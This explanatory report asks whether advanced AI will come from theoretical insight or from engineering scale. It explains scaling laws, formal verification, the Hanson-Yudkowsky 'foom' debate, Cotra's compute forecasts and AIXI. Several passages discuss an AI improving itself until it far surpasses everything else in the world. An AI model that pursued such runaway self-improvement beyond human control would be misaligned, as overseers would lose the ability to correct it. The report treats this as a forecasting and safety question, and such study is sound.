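# Theoretical research or engineering scale as the route to advanced AI

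## What the question asks

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work. Many writers call it "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "strong AI", though their definitions differ. Researchers have long disagreed about how to build it. Some have expected a theoretical breakthrough, perhaps by a small group that works out what intelligence is. Others have expected engineers to succeed by scaling up the kinds of systems they already know how to build. A related dispute about safety is whether researchers must finish certain formal work in mathematics and philosophy before anyone can give a machine human values.

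The question of route (what kind of work produces advanced AI) is separate from the question of order (whether some formal work has to come before an AI is given its values), and answering one does not settle the other. People often confuse the two because someone who thinks that intelligence needs a theory will probably think that safe intelligence needs one too.

Suppose a company reaches advanced AI only by enlarging a known kind of system, and the new system runs a chemical plant well in every test. The engineers cannot test it on emergencies that nobody has thought of. If the only way to know what it would do in those emergencies is to prove a theorem about its behavior, the company needs theory for safety even though it needed none for capability. Now suppose a small group proves a theorem about learning and builds advanced AI directly from it, then shapes the machine's conduct by training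 it on people's ratings of its answers. If that works well enough, the group will have built the machine from pure mathematics without ever writing a formal account of human values.

Both stories are invented, and either may prove impossible for reasons nobody yet knows. But neither contradicts itself, which is all that independence requires. The separation also appears in practical proposals. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a plan for AI with mathematical safety guarantees, places no condition on how developers produced the AI at the core of the system.

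### Theory, empirical ideas and scaling

In this dispute, theory means mathematical definitions and theorems about intelligence, learning or values, worked out before or apart from experiment. An example is a proof that a learning procedure, given enough data, must end up with the best available predictions. An empirical idea is a new method that researchers find and judge by trying it, with little theory behind it. For example, a researcher might change part of a system, see the error fall and keep the change, perhaps without ever learning why it helped. Scaling means improving a system with more computation, more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) while the method stays the same.

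Real projects combine theoretical research and engineering scale. A researcher who tries a new method may have a partial mathematical reason for it, and a very large training run needs many small inventions to keep going. So the dispute is mostly about which mattered more, which depends on whether anyone would have found the method without the theorem and whether the old method would have achieved the same result with the new budget.

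### How developers train a model, and what compute is

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes them as layers of simple processing units, loosely inspired by neurons in the brain. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and the weights make up most of the network's parameters.

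During training, a language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then works out which small change to each of the model's weights would have made the actual next token more probable, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. The process repeats over billions or trillions of examples. Developers don't write in rules of grammar or facts about France; the model's ability to use either comes from these adjustments. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. In post-training, developers adjust the model further, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check.

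Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model, though the word can also mean the chips themselves. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (Jha, Onuţu and colleagues, 2026) uses a common estimate of training compute, C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. By this estimate, training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ operations, or 1.2 × 10²⁰. Developers can also use compute after training by letting a model work through intermediate steps before it answers, which the estimate doesn't count.

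### What a scaling law is

Engineers measure a language model's error by its loss. If the model gave the correct next token probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p, and the figure they report is the average over a large body of text. Lower is better. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this loss to the compute, data or parameters used. In its basic form for compute it reads:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

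- L(C) is the loss of the best model that one can train with compute C.
- E is the irreducible error, the level that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. Text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect reader, so some loss always remains.
- A is a positive constant that sets the size of the remaining error for a given method.
- a is a positive exponent that sets how quickly the remaining error shrinks.

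The term A·C^(−a) is the reducible error, the part that more compute can remove. If C grows tenfold, the term becomes A·(10C)^(−a), which is 10^(−a) times its previous value. This factor doesn't depend on C, so each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible error.

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives a = 0.154 and E = 1.69 for Chinchilla, a 2022 language model. Since 10^(−0.154) is about 0.70, ten times the compute leaves 70% of the reducible error. The table applies this to an imaginary model that starts with a reducible error of 0.50. Its last column converts the loss into the geometric average probability of the correct token.

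| Compute | Reducible error | Total loss | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.50 | 2.19 | 11% |
| 10× | 0.35 | 2.04 | 13% |
| 100× | 0.25 | 1.94 | 14% |
| 1,000× | 0.17 | 1.86 | 16% |

Halving the reducible error at this exponent takes about 90 times the compute. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the model can do at a loss of 1.94 that it could not do at 2.19, and the formula does not predict this.

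An exponent tells a reader very little without its E, the floor on the loss. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives an exponent of about 0.054, which looks much worse than 0.154, but its formula has no E. Its exponent describes the whole loss, including the floor, so it has to be smaller. Even for a single set of training runs in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, the fitted exponent ranges from 0.048 to 0.074 depending on how high a floor the fit allows.

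To find the constants, researchers train many smaller models with different sizes, amounts of data and settings, keep the lowest loss at each level of compute, and fit the curve to those points. The choice of points can matter a lot. Jha and colleagues nearly reproduced the curve from their full set of 14 points using one set of four, but missed it using another. A good fit can help predict the loss of a much larger model. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI forecast its final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) records that the forecast was accurate.

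A scaling law of this kind is a curve fitted to measurements, not theory in the sense above, though it looks mathematical. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a local model of the data, because different experimental regimes can have different slopes. Nobody can deduce from the fit alone that the curve will continue.

The formula also gives a new method's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If a method lowers A and leaves E and a alone, the gain is (old A ÷ new A)^(1/a), the same at every scale. With a = 0.154, a 10% cut in A has about the same effect as doubling compute. If a method raises the exponent a instead, its gain grows with compute, making it a scale-dependent improvement. This matters for the dispute because someone who tried such a method only on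 small models could easily discard it.

### Utility functions, specifications and proofs

The question of order uses a different vocabulary, mostly from decision theory and computer science. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that an agent can rank outcomes by preference. In expected utility theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the agent weights these numbers by probability and picks the option with the highest expected utility. Arbital's *Utility function* gives an example in which chocolate ice cream is worth 8, vanilla 5 and no ice cream 0. A 50% chance of chocolate, with nothing otherwise, is then worth 4, and a 70% chance is worth 5.6, so the agent prefers a certain vanilla to the 50% chance but not to the 70% chance.

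To give a machine human values in this form, researchers would have to find such numbers for everything people care about, or a procedure that finds them. Training a network does not automatically produce these numbers. The loss measures the error in the network's guesses during training, not what the finished system prefers, if it prefers anything.

A specification is more modest. It states precisely, in a formal language, what a system must or must not do. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) give the example of a self-driving car that has to keep a minimum distance from any other object while it moves. An engineer can write that requirement as an inequality between two lengths, without a theory of human values. The same car contains a component that tells people apart from other objects, and they ask what a specification for that component would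 be. They suggest specifying the behavior of the whole car rather than the component. A specification of this type sorts behavior into acceptable and unacceptable, whereas a utility function would rank all of it. The dispute over order is partly about whether a few statements like the one about distance could ever be enough for a machine with wide powers.

A proof is a chain of steps, each of which follows by a rule of logic from axioms or earlier steps. People make mistakes in proofs. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, gives some cautionary cases from cryptography. One is a 2007 digital signature scheme that came with a four-page proof of security. Two years later, other researchers broke the scheme, and the proof turned out to contain an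 error. Proof assistants, software such as Lean and Isabelle, guard against such errors by checking every step.

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with machine checking, that a system meets its specification. Seshia and colleagues describe three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to verify. The output is yes or no, and a no typically comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the property. The advantage over testing is that a proof can cover every possible input, even when there are too many to test. For example, a routine that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs.

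### Proving something about a program or about the world

That coverage extends only to the things the proof describes. A proof that a program sorts every list correctly is about mathematical objects, namely lists and the rules of a programming language. To prove that a car never hits anything, somebody also has to write a mathematical description of brakes, roads and pedestrians. For AI, that description is the world model, an account of how the surroundings respond to the system's actions.

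Suppose a proof shows that a car traveling at 20 meters per second can always stop within 40 meters. The proof assumes that the brakes act at once and slow the car by 5 meters per second every second. On ice, the brakes slow the car by only 2 meters per second every second, so it needs 100 meters to stop. The proof is still valid, but its conclusion doesn't apply on ice because its assumption about the brakes is false there.

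The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that program verification is impossible in principle, because programs run on physical computers and a proof about a program in the abstract can never guarantee what the machine will do. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that this objection works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary. Physicists routinely prove theorems about mathematical models of planets and get good predictions from them. Paulson seems right that such proofs are useful, but Fetzer's point that a theorem covers only the model still holds, and Paulson himself accepts that any model could be wrong. How useful a proof is in practice depends on how well the model fits, which people find out by measuring.

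The specification can fail too. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption system was as hard as factoring a large number. As MIRI recounts, Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break it much more easily by tricking a user into decrypting a chosen message. The proof was correct, but its formal account of what an attacker might do was too narrow, and nothing inside a proof can reveal that. The gap between a specification and the wish behind it is fairly small for "keep a minimum distance" but could be enormous for "act on human values".

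### What would count in favor of each route

The case for scaling grows stronger if developers keep the method fixed, add compute and data, and continue to see new abilities until the system can do most intellectual work. A falling loss would not be enough by itself. In *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), a podcaster stages a debate between a believer in scaling and a skeptic, whose best point is that nobody wants next-token prediction for its own sake. The relevant measure is performance on long, unfamiliar tasks that a model cannot have memorized. The case for scaling would weaken if the loss kept falling as predicted while performance on these tasks stalled, or if usable data ran out and nobody found a substitute.

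If a new method does far better than an old one with the same compute, and the old one cannot catch up even with much more, the improvement came from the idea behind the new method. If that idea was empirical, the laboratory notebooks should also show many trials and few derivations.

Theory has the hardest test to pass because successes are easy to explain afterwards. Patel's believer points out that engineers had steam engines about a century before anyone fully understood thermodynamics. A theorem that explains an existing success therefore does not support theory as the route. A definition or theorem would support it by coming first and leading people to build a system that they would not otherwise have tried and that beat rivals with larger budgets.

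The evidence will rarely be this clear. Large budgets pay for more experiments, so compute helps produce ideas as well as bigger models. An improvement that depends on scale can't be credited to the method or the compute alone, because the method is worth little without the compute and the compute is worth less without the method. Anyone who divides the credit has to say what they are holding fixed.

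Because "formal work must come first" is a claim of necessity, a single advanced system that had good values without such work would refute it. But people would have to know that its values were good, and a system that had merely behaved well so far would look the same from outside. A failure would also be ambiguous, since it might result from the lack of formal work or only from the developers' carelessness.

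## Forecasts made before 2022: a few deep insights, many small ones, or enough compute

Before 2022, forecasters could not test the rival routes this way because no AI system was capable enough. They argued instead from economic history, the evolution of the human brain, and past progress in computer science.

The most detailed early argument ran on a blog in late 2008, between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute now called MIRI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprinted the posts and comments the two men exchanged beneath them. They mainly discussed "foom", their word for an AI that improves itself so quickly that within weeks or hours it far surpasses everything else in the world. Whether that could happen depended heavily on how many ideas AI requires. The first project to have the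 ideas might leave everyone else behind if there are only a few large ones, but if there are thousands of small ones, rivals will copy most of them before any single project can pull away.

### Why Yudkowsky thought a few insights could be enough

By an insight Yudkowsky meant a piece of knowledge that lowers the cost of solving a whole range of problems. His example was calculus, which made routine a large number of physics problems that had each needed separate ingenuity. Programmers with insights of this kind into intelligence, he thought, might gain a sudden advantage over programmers without them. His argument that one small project could then get far ahead went roughly as follows:

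1. A better design for a mind can be worth more than additional minds. A chimpanzee shares about 95% of human DNA, by his figure, and has a brain about a quarter the size of a person's, yet four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one human. Evolution needed only a few million years to produce the difference.
2. The human brain is a poor design with slow parts. A neuron fires about a hundred times a second, while a processor of 2008 ran through two billion cycles. Someone who understood intelligence might therefore match a human mind on a desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996. Yudkowsky called this a rough guess with no real numbers behind it.
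3. An AI that can do AI research improves the very thing that makes the improvements, so each gain can lead to further gains.
4. The gains stay inside the project. Two AIs with different designs would store even their idea of an apple in what amounts to different languages, so they could not easily trade what they had learned. In 2008, programmers who wrote a new AI system did not buy ready-made knowledge for it.

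The claim about self-improvement depends on a ratio, k, that Yudkowsky borrowed from nuclear physics. In an atomic pile, k is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. For an AI, it would be the amount of further improvement that each improvement brings. Yudkowsky illustrated a low k with a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that speeds up its own code by 20%. It then has time for 20% more optimizing, which raises the total gain to 24%, then to 24.8%, and never past 25%. Each round adds a fifth of what the previous round added, so k is 0.2 and the total approaches 0.20 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.25. When k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. The first self-sustaining pile, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes, but it would have leveled off if k had been 0.9994.

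Nobody knew what k would be for an AI, and Yudkowsky didn't claim to. He also called the chimpanzee comparison only a light suggestion, since a few million years is long enough for many separate adaptations, and the gap between the species might be the sum of them. This conceded a lot to Hanson, who expected AI to advance through a long series of improvements much like that.

Yudkowsky thought there were possible routes besides insight. He accepted that copying a brain in enough detail would eventually work, and so would rerunning evolution, though rerunning evolution might take a computer the size of the Moon. Programmers with partial insight might also build a crude but fast AI that improved itself past them, which he considered the major nightmare scenario. He thought it less likely that researchers would push an AI smoothly up to average human ability while it remained unable to do AI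 research, and said this outcome would count somewhat against him.

He himself preferred theory largely out of concern for safety. He thought only programmers with strong insight could build an AI whose goals stayed good while it rewrote itself. He recalled being asked whether he used neural networks and answering "emphatically not", because people who didn't know how their AI worked had no grounds to expect a good outcome. This was more a claim that understanding should come before building than a forecast of what other people would build.

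### Why Hanson expected many modest innovations

Hanson began with Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse. Engelbart planned to build tools that would help his team build better tools, which is about as close as a group of people can come to a self-improving AI. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals. But in the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team broke up. The tools had apparently not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson argued that a few key insights are rarely enough, and that most tools also need thousands of small ones, which accumulate over time across a large community of builders and users.

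Hanson then asked what makes one competitor finish far ahead of the rest. The gap is larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices than when it depends on many small ones. It shrinks when information leaks or firms share standards, because rivals can copy whatever works. Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's factors and added some of his own, so the two differed mainly over which factors would matter most in AI.

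Hanson thought that AI would improve mostly through many small insights rather than a few deep ones. He divided an AI system into its architecture (its most important and least modular features) and its content (its many small modular features). If AIs improve mostly by accumulating content, and developers share much of it, the whole industry may grow quickly without any one firm getting far ahead. He also considered a project that found twenty deep insights, each of which doubled its system's effectiveness. The system would become about a million times as effective (2²⁰), but Hanson thought even that was nowhere near enough to outdo the rest of the world. The world in 2008 had roughly 670 million times as many people as a ten-person project. In the AI research he had looked at, he saw endless rearrangements of a few old architectural ideas.

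Hanson's interest in content led him to admire Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat and his staff entered common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky considered Cyc hopeless and said he would not fear it even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon. Hanson wrote that creating human-level intelligence by "just feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture is pure fantasy." In a more moderate comment, he said developers would have to find a way to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage." He also thought that emulations, his term for human brains scanned and run as software, might arrive before AI.

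In 2010 Hanson compared minds to cities. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how people have organized themselves on it. But a good city depends on getting many details right, so nobody worries that a genius will discover a deep theory of cities and build one that makes every other city obsolete. He expected minds to improve in the same gradual way.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky could measure how many insights AI needed. Hanson asked what evidence anyone had for a dense sequence of powerful architectural insights. Yudkowsky replied to a similar doubt by separating the question of whether compact insights into intelligence exist from the question of whether a group of a given size could find them in a reasonable time. Hanson's evidence bears mostly on the second question. Engelbart's failure is a reason to doubt small teams, but it is little evidence about whether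 the principles of intelligence are simple. The chimpanzee comparison bears on the first question, but it can't be used to estimate how long people would need, because evolution doesn't work as a research team does.

### AlphaGo Zero in 2017

Nine years later the argument resumed over a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned without any human games or hand-made features and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, called it evidence for his side. People had spent centuries accumulating knowledge of Go, the sort of content Hanson had expected to matter, and DeepMind built a stronger player without using any of it. The program was also simpler than its predecessor, using one neural network instead of two. A single laboratory had built it without buying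 components from a wide market of specialized firms.

In the same essay, Yudkowsky admits that he had not predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He read the loss as support for his position, because events had turned out more extreme than even he expected. That is reasonable as far as speed is concerned, but he can claim only limited credit for an event his theory did not predict.

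Hanson replied that computer science had already produced many simple tools with superhuman ability at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a straight line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. Most useful software combines such tools in complicated ways, and he expected a system as broad as the world economy to need the same complexity. He estimated that reaching human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress. He did not think either view could be clearly proven wrong yet. *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, published by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, lists some evidence that would shift his view. It includes large, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance and signs of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains.

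Hanson had the stronger argument about breadth. Go has exact rules, and a computer can easily play it millions of times, which is not true of running a company or testing a drug. Yudkowsky acknowledged that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system. Still, one fairly simple method had replaced a large body of human knowledge, and Hanson's view gave little reason to expect that. The result also supported good architecture more than theory. In this report's terms, the method was an empirical idea combined with a lot of compute. DeepMind's researchers found it by building and testing systems, and according to their paper, the program played 4.9 million games against itself in those three days.

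### How small a team?

Yudkowsky did not specify a number of people in his 2008 argument. The best-known figure comes from a 2010 forum discussion, in which somebody doubted that a small team would develop AI in secret. Another participant agreed that this was very unlikely, but reported that Anna Salamon, who worked at the Singularity Institute (MIRI's earlier name), had once described the requirement as something like nine people of Fields Medal caliber plus an eventual revolution in method. The Fields Medal is among the highest honors in mathematics. The figure is second-hand and the wording approximate, so it can't be treated as the institute's forecast. It raised the participant's own probability only from "negligible" to "very small", but that seemed to the participant enough to justify somebody exploring the idea, given the stakes.

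Anyone who expects nine mathematicians to be enough must believe that the hard part is conceptual, because nine people cannot run a large engineering operation. But that forecast depends mostly on a revolution in method, and nobody could say how likely one was. A later contributor to the same forum compared AI with the Manhattan Project, which employed 21 past or future Nobel laureates. AI attracted a much smaller share of the world's scientific talent, so a small group could more easily stand out. The contributor thought the institute was still far from being able to recruit a strong enough team.

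### Christiano's case for building it from known parts

In the 2016 essay *Prosaic AI Alignment*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described "prosaic AGI", an AI that can replicate human behavior even though its developers have discovered nothing fundamentally new about how intelligence works.

Christiano started from methods that researchers already had or were exploring. A large neural network might reproduce what people do quickly and without deliberation. Developers could then connect the network to simple mechanisms for memory and attention, which would let it work through longer problems. They could train the whole system by a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts itself to earn more reward. Because each part was plausible, Christiano concluded that the combination might be enough to produce advanced AI. He gave no formula or date, and claimed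 only that this outcome was plausible.

The essay argued that if prosaic AI was a serious possibility, researchers could immediately start studying how to control advanced AI, because they already had a fair idea of its design. Many people thought such work was useless until someone knew what advanced AI would look like. The essay added that researchers could not count on a later theory of intelligence to make the problem easier, since developers might reach advanced AI without finding one.

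Christiano expected fairly continuous progress and debated this at length with Yudkowsky in late 2021. One of their conversations covered EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari video games from much less play than earlier programs needed. Yudkowsky said the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to modern AI, though two weeks earlier he had noted a small piece of evidence on Christiano's side. EfficientZero may well have been a jump in performance, but its developers achieved it by improving MuZero, an existing DeepMind method. Even if Christiano was wrong about how smooth progress is, he could still be right that progress doesn't require a theory of intelligence.

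### Counting insights

In the late 2010s, the Median Group, a small research organization, tried to forecast advanced AI by counting insights. Its researchers made a dated list of past advances that seemed important for AI and estimated how often new ones arrived. Users of the model enter their own estimate of the fraction of necessary insights that people have already found. From that fraction and the rate of new insights, the model calculates the probability that advanced AI will have arrived by each future year.

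The core of the calculation is short. If people have found n insights, which make up a fraction f of the total, then n(1 − f)/f remain. At r new insights a year, finding them takes n(1 − f)/(f·r) years. The table uses invented numbers, 100 past insights and a rate of 1.5 a year:

| Fraction already found | Insights remaining | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 267 |
| 50% | 100 | 67 |
| 80% | 25 | 17 |

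The historical list fixes n and r fairly well, but the answer depends mostly on f, and no list can provide evidence for that. Someone who thinks AI is nearly solved gets a date within a working lifetime, while someone who thinks it has barely begun gets one centuries away. A simple count also gives every insight equal weight, whereas Hanson guessed in 2008 that a few insights help with a very wide range of problems and a great many help with only a narrow one. Hindsight affects the list as well, because people remember the ideas that later proved useful and may not yet recognize the important ideas of the last few years.

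The model also assumes that a lack of insights is what limits progress. Enlarging a known system tenfold would not change the count of insights, even if the larger system could do far more.

### Forecasting from the compute of brains and evolution

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, took nearly the opposite approach in a 2020 draft report. She asked when someone would be able to afford enough compute to train a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This threshold is based on an AI's effects on the world, while this report defines advanced AI by its skill.

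Her first input was the compute that training would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew this, so she used six biological comparisons, or "anchors", and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | What sets the amount of training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The operations that a brain performs while a person grows up and learns | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network of roughly brain size that gets feedback within minutes | 20% |
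| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has units of information | 10% |
| Evolution | The operations of all ancestral nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that none of these was right. The lifetime anchor is about 10²⁴ operations, based on a brain that performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years. The evolution anchor is about 10⁴¹ operations, or 10¹⁷ times as many.

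The forecast date is the year in which affordable compute first exceeds the amount required, and it depends on three further inputs. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the necessary compute every two to three years and that the compute a dollar buys would double about every two and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach a billion dollars by 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of a large country's economic output.

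In a simplified version of the calculation, the largest affordable training run in 2020 used 10²⁴ operations and transformative AI needs 10³⁴, a gap of about 33 doublings. If better methods and lower computing prices each double the effective computation available every two and a half years, each adds 0.4 doublings a year, and rising spending adds another 0.5. At 1.3 doublings a year, the gap closes in about 26 years, in the mid-2040s. If the requirement were 10⁴¹, ten million times higher, the date would move back by only 18 years, provided that spending could keep growing. Exponential growth this fast makes even enormous uncertainty about biology look manageable. Cotra's full calculation gave a median of about 2050, and in 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040.

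### Yudkowsky's objection, and the replies

Yudkowsky had dismissed this style of forecast long before Cotra's report. In 2008 he pointed out that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted the computing power of 2008 almost correctly and argued that it would equal a human brain's. Computers reached that power on schedule, but no comparable mind appeared. Hanson and Yudkowsky also discussed the habit of planning to buy as many operations per second as a brain performs and run the best available neural networks on them. Yudkowsky thought such plans appealed to people mainly because they made it seem possible to build AI without understanding it.

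He developed the objection in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, arguing that a brain and an AI use computation differently, so the amount one needs is very weak evidence of how much the other needs. He compared the method to forecasting AI from the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts. Nobody would expect a mind to appear when computers reached that figure. The amount of compute an AI needs depends on what its designers know, and a new idea can suddenly lower it by a factor that no smooth trend predicts.

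Holden Karnofsky, one of the founders of Open Philanthropy, replied that he used Cotra's report more to set a rough bound than to pick a year. If training is unlikely to need more compute than all of evolution, and people can probably afford that much before 2100, then transformative AI is likely this century. Most of Yudkowsky's complaints, if correct, would imply an earlier date. Cotra's model has a term for better methods, and its anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, so it does not assume that an AI must work as efficiently as a brain.

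Karnofsky's answer works well against the view that advanced AI is centuries away, but it does less to settle whether the route is theoretical research or engineering scale. Evolution's compute would be a secure upper limit only for people who knew how to set up a search as effective as evolution's, and working that out might itself require the missing insight. However, Yudkowsky's 2008 guess about desktop computers also came from comparing neurons with transistors. If biology is no use for estimating the compute that AI needs, it doesn't support his low estimate either.

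### How the forecasts look in October 2026

People still disagree about whether any existing system counts as advanced AI, so it is too early to judge any forecast conclusively. But the most capable systems are far more general than any system from 2008, and it is now clear how developers built them.

Yudkowsky was right that broad ability would appear in single systems. He had argued that a program with human-like skill at biological research would need a mind that could learn many other jobs too, and a single language model can now write code, translate and answer medical questions. He was wrong about the method. The leading systems are neural networks that their developers cannot fully explain, and training one takes vastly more hardware than a desktop computer. He later acknowledged that deep learning had scaled and generalized faster and earlier than the view he had defended against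 Hanson implied. So far, researchers have also improved AI in roughly the gradual way he considered less likely. It is still unknown whether an AI that does its own research will bring a sudden jump.

Hanson's record is just as mixed. Language models learn mostly from raw text, without a hand-built store of facts like Cyc, which is very nearly what he called fantasy. But that text is a large part of the human heritage he said an AI would need to inherit. He was also right that developers would converge on common designs and share content. Thousands of companies now start from a network that someone else has trained, whereas Yudkowsky had expected each project to do its own learning. Emulations have not come first, and an estimate of centuries looks hard to defend after recent progress. Researchers have since tried to measure how much of that progress came from many small improvements, and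 how much from a few large ones or from compute.

No group of nine mathematicians has produced advanced AI or a theory that comes close. This is only weak evidence against the remark attributed to Salamon, since even the person who reported it gave the idea a very small probability. Any such group would now have to overtake companies with enormous budgets and a long lead.

Christiano's account of the route has held up best. As he described, developers started with large networks that imitate human text, gave them attention and longer working memory, and added reinforcement learning. He claimed only that this path might work, which made his forecast easier to satisfy than one with a date. It is still unclear whether the same methods are enough to reach advanced AI or whether some human ability will require a new idea.

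The Median Group never identified which insights were missing, so its model can't be scored on whether research or scale is the route to advanced AI. Cotra's report was right to treat compute as a central constraint, and wealthy companies did choose to spend heavily on it. Her dates are still in the future. Even if one proves correct, it would not validate the biological anchors, because a forecaster could have reached the same year by extrapolating spending and better methods, without any comparison to brains. Yudkowsky's objection will remain unresolved until somebody can say how much compute advanced AI took and how much less it would have taken with better ideas.

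## AIXI, a mathematical theory of intelligence that cannot be run

A candidate for a deep insight into intelligence already existed when Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about such insights. In April 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, defined an agent that he argued was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. He later named it AIXI. Hutter defined the agent before anyone had built a system based on it, so its history is a good test of whether a theory of intelligence leads people to build an intelligent machine.

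AIXI combines two older theories. Decision theory needs a probability for each outcome, and Solomonoff induction supplies it when the agent doesn't know it.

### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method for predicting the next symbol in a sequence. He treated every computer program whose output begins with the data as a possible explanation of the data, and gave each one a weight of 2^(−length), with the length in bits. The total weight of the programs that reproduce a string x is its prior probability:

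M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p. The weight equals the chance of producing the program by flipping a coin for each bit, so short programs count much more than long ones. All the programs run on one universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x).

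Suppose that only two programs reproduce the data so far, one of 10 bits and one of 13 bits. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, a ratio of 8 to 1. If the 10-bit program outputs 0 next and the 13-bit program outputs 1, the method gives 0 a probability of 8/9, or about 89%. A single wrong symbol eliminates a program, however short, so if a 1 then appears, the 13-bit program holds all the remaining weight. If both programs had output the correct symbol, the ratio would have stayed at 8 to 1. In the full method, infinitely many longer programs also fit the data, so no prediction is completely certain.

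Solomonoff proved that if a computable process generates the data, the predicted probabilities converge to the true ones. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) gives a version of this result for agents, in which the expected squared errors of all predictions sum to at most K × ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the process. For a process that takes 100 bits to describe, the total is at most about 69, even over infinitely many predictions.

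Nobody can run the method, because some programs compute forever without finishing the string, and no general procedure can distinguish them from programs that are just slow. A computer can run more programs for longer, adding the weight of each one that finishes the string, and the sum will rise toward M(x), but as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains, nobody can tell how close it is. A cleverer algorithm would not help, since any predictor with the same guarantee must also be incomputable, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020).

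### The AIXI equation

Hutter extended the method from predicting to acting. An agent goes through a series of cycles, and in each one it takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes AIXI's choice of action in one line:

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

- k is the current cycle and m is the last cycle of the agent's life.
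- aₖ, oₖ and rₖ are the action, observation and reward in cycle k.
- q is a program that might describe the agent's surroundings, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits.
- Σ_q adds the weights of all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. This means that q, running on the universal machine U with the agent's actions as input, produces exactly those observations and rewards.
- Each of the other Σ signs adds up the possible observations and rewards in one cycle, and each max picks the best action in one cycle. "Arg max" returns the action itself rather than its value.

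The equation is easiest to read from right to left. It weights each possible future by the programs that fit both that future and the agent's whole past, then multiplies that weight by the total reward. It then works backward from the last cycle to find the action with the highest expected total reward.

Suppose that the 10-bit and 13-bit programs now describe two possible worlds. The left button gives a reward of 1 in both, while the right button gives nothing in the 10-bit world and 5 in the 13-bit world. With one cycle left, the right button has an expected reward of 5/9, so AIXI presses left. With ten cycles left, it presses right first. It has a 1 in 9 chance of finding that it is in the better world, where it receives 50 in total. Otherwise it goes back to the left button and receives 9. The expected total is about 13.6, compared with 10 for always pressing left. This exploration follows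 from AIXI's equation, without a separate rule for curiosity.

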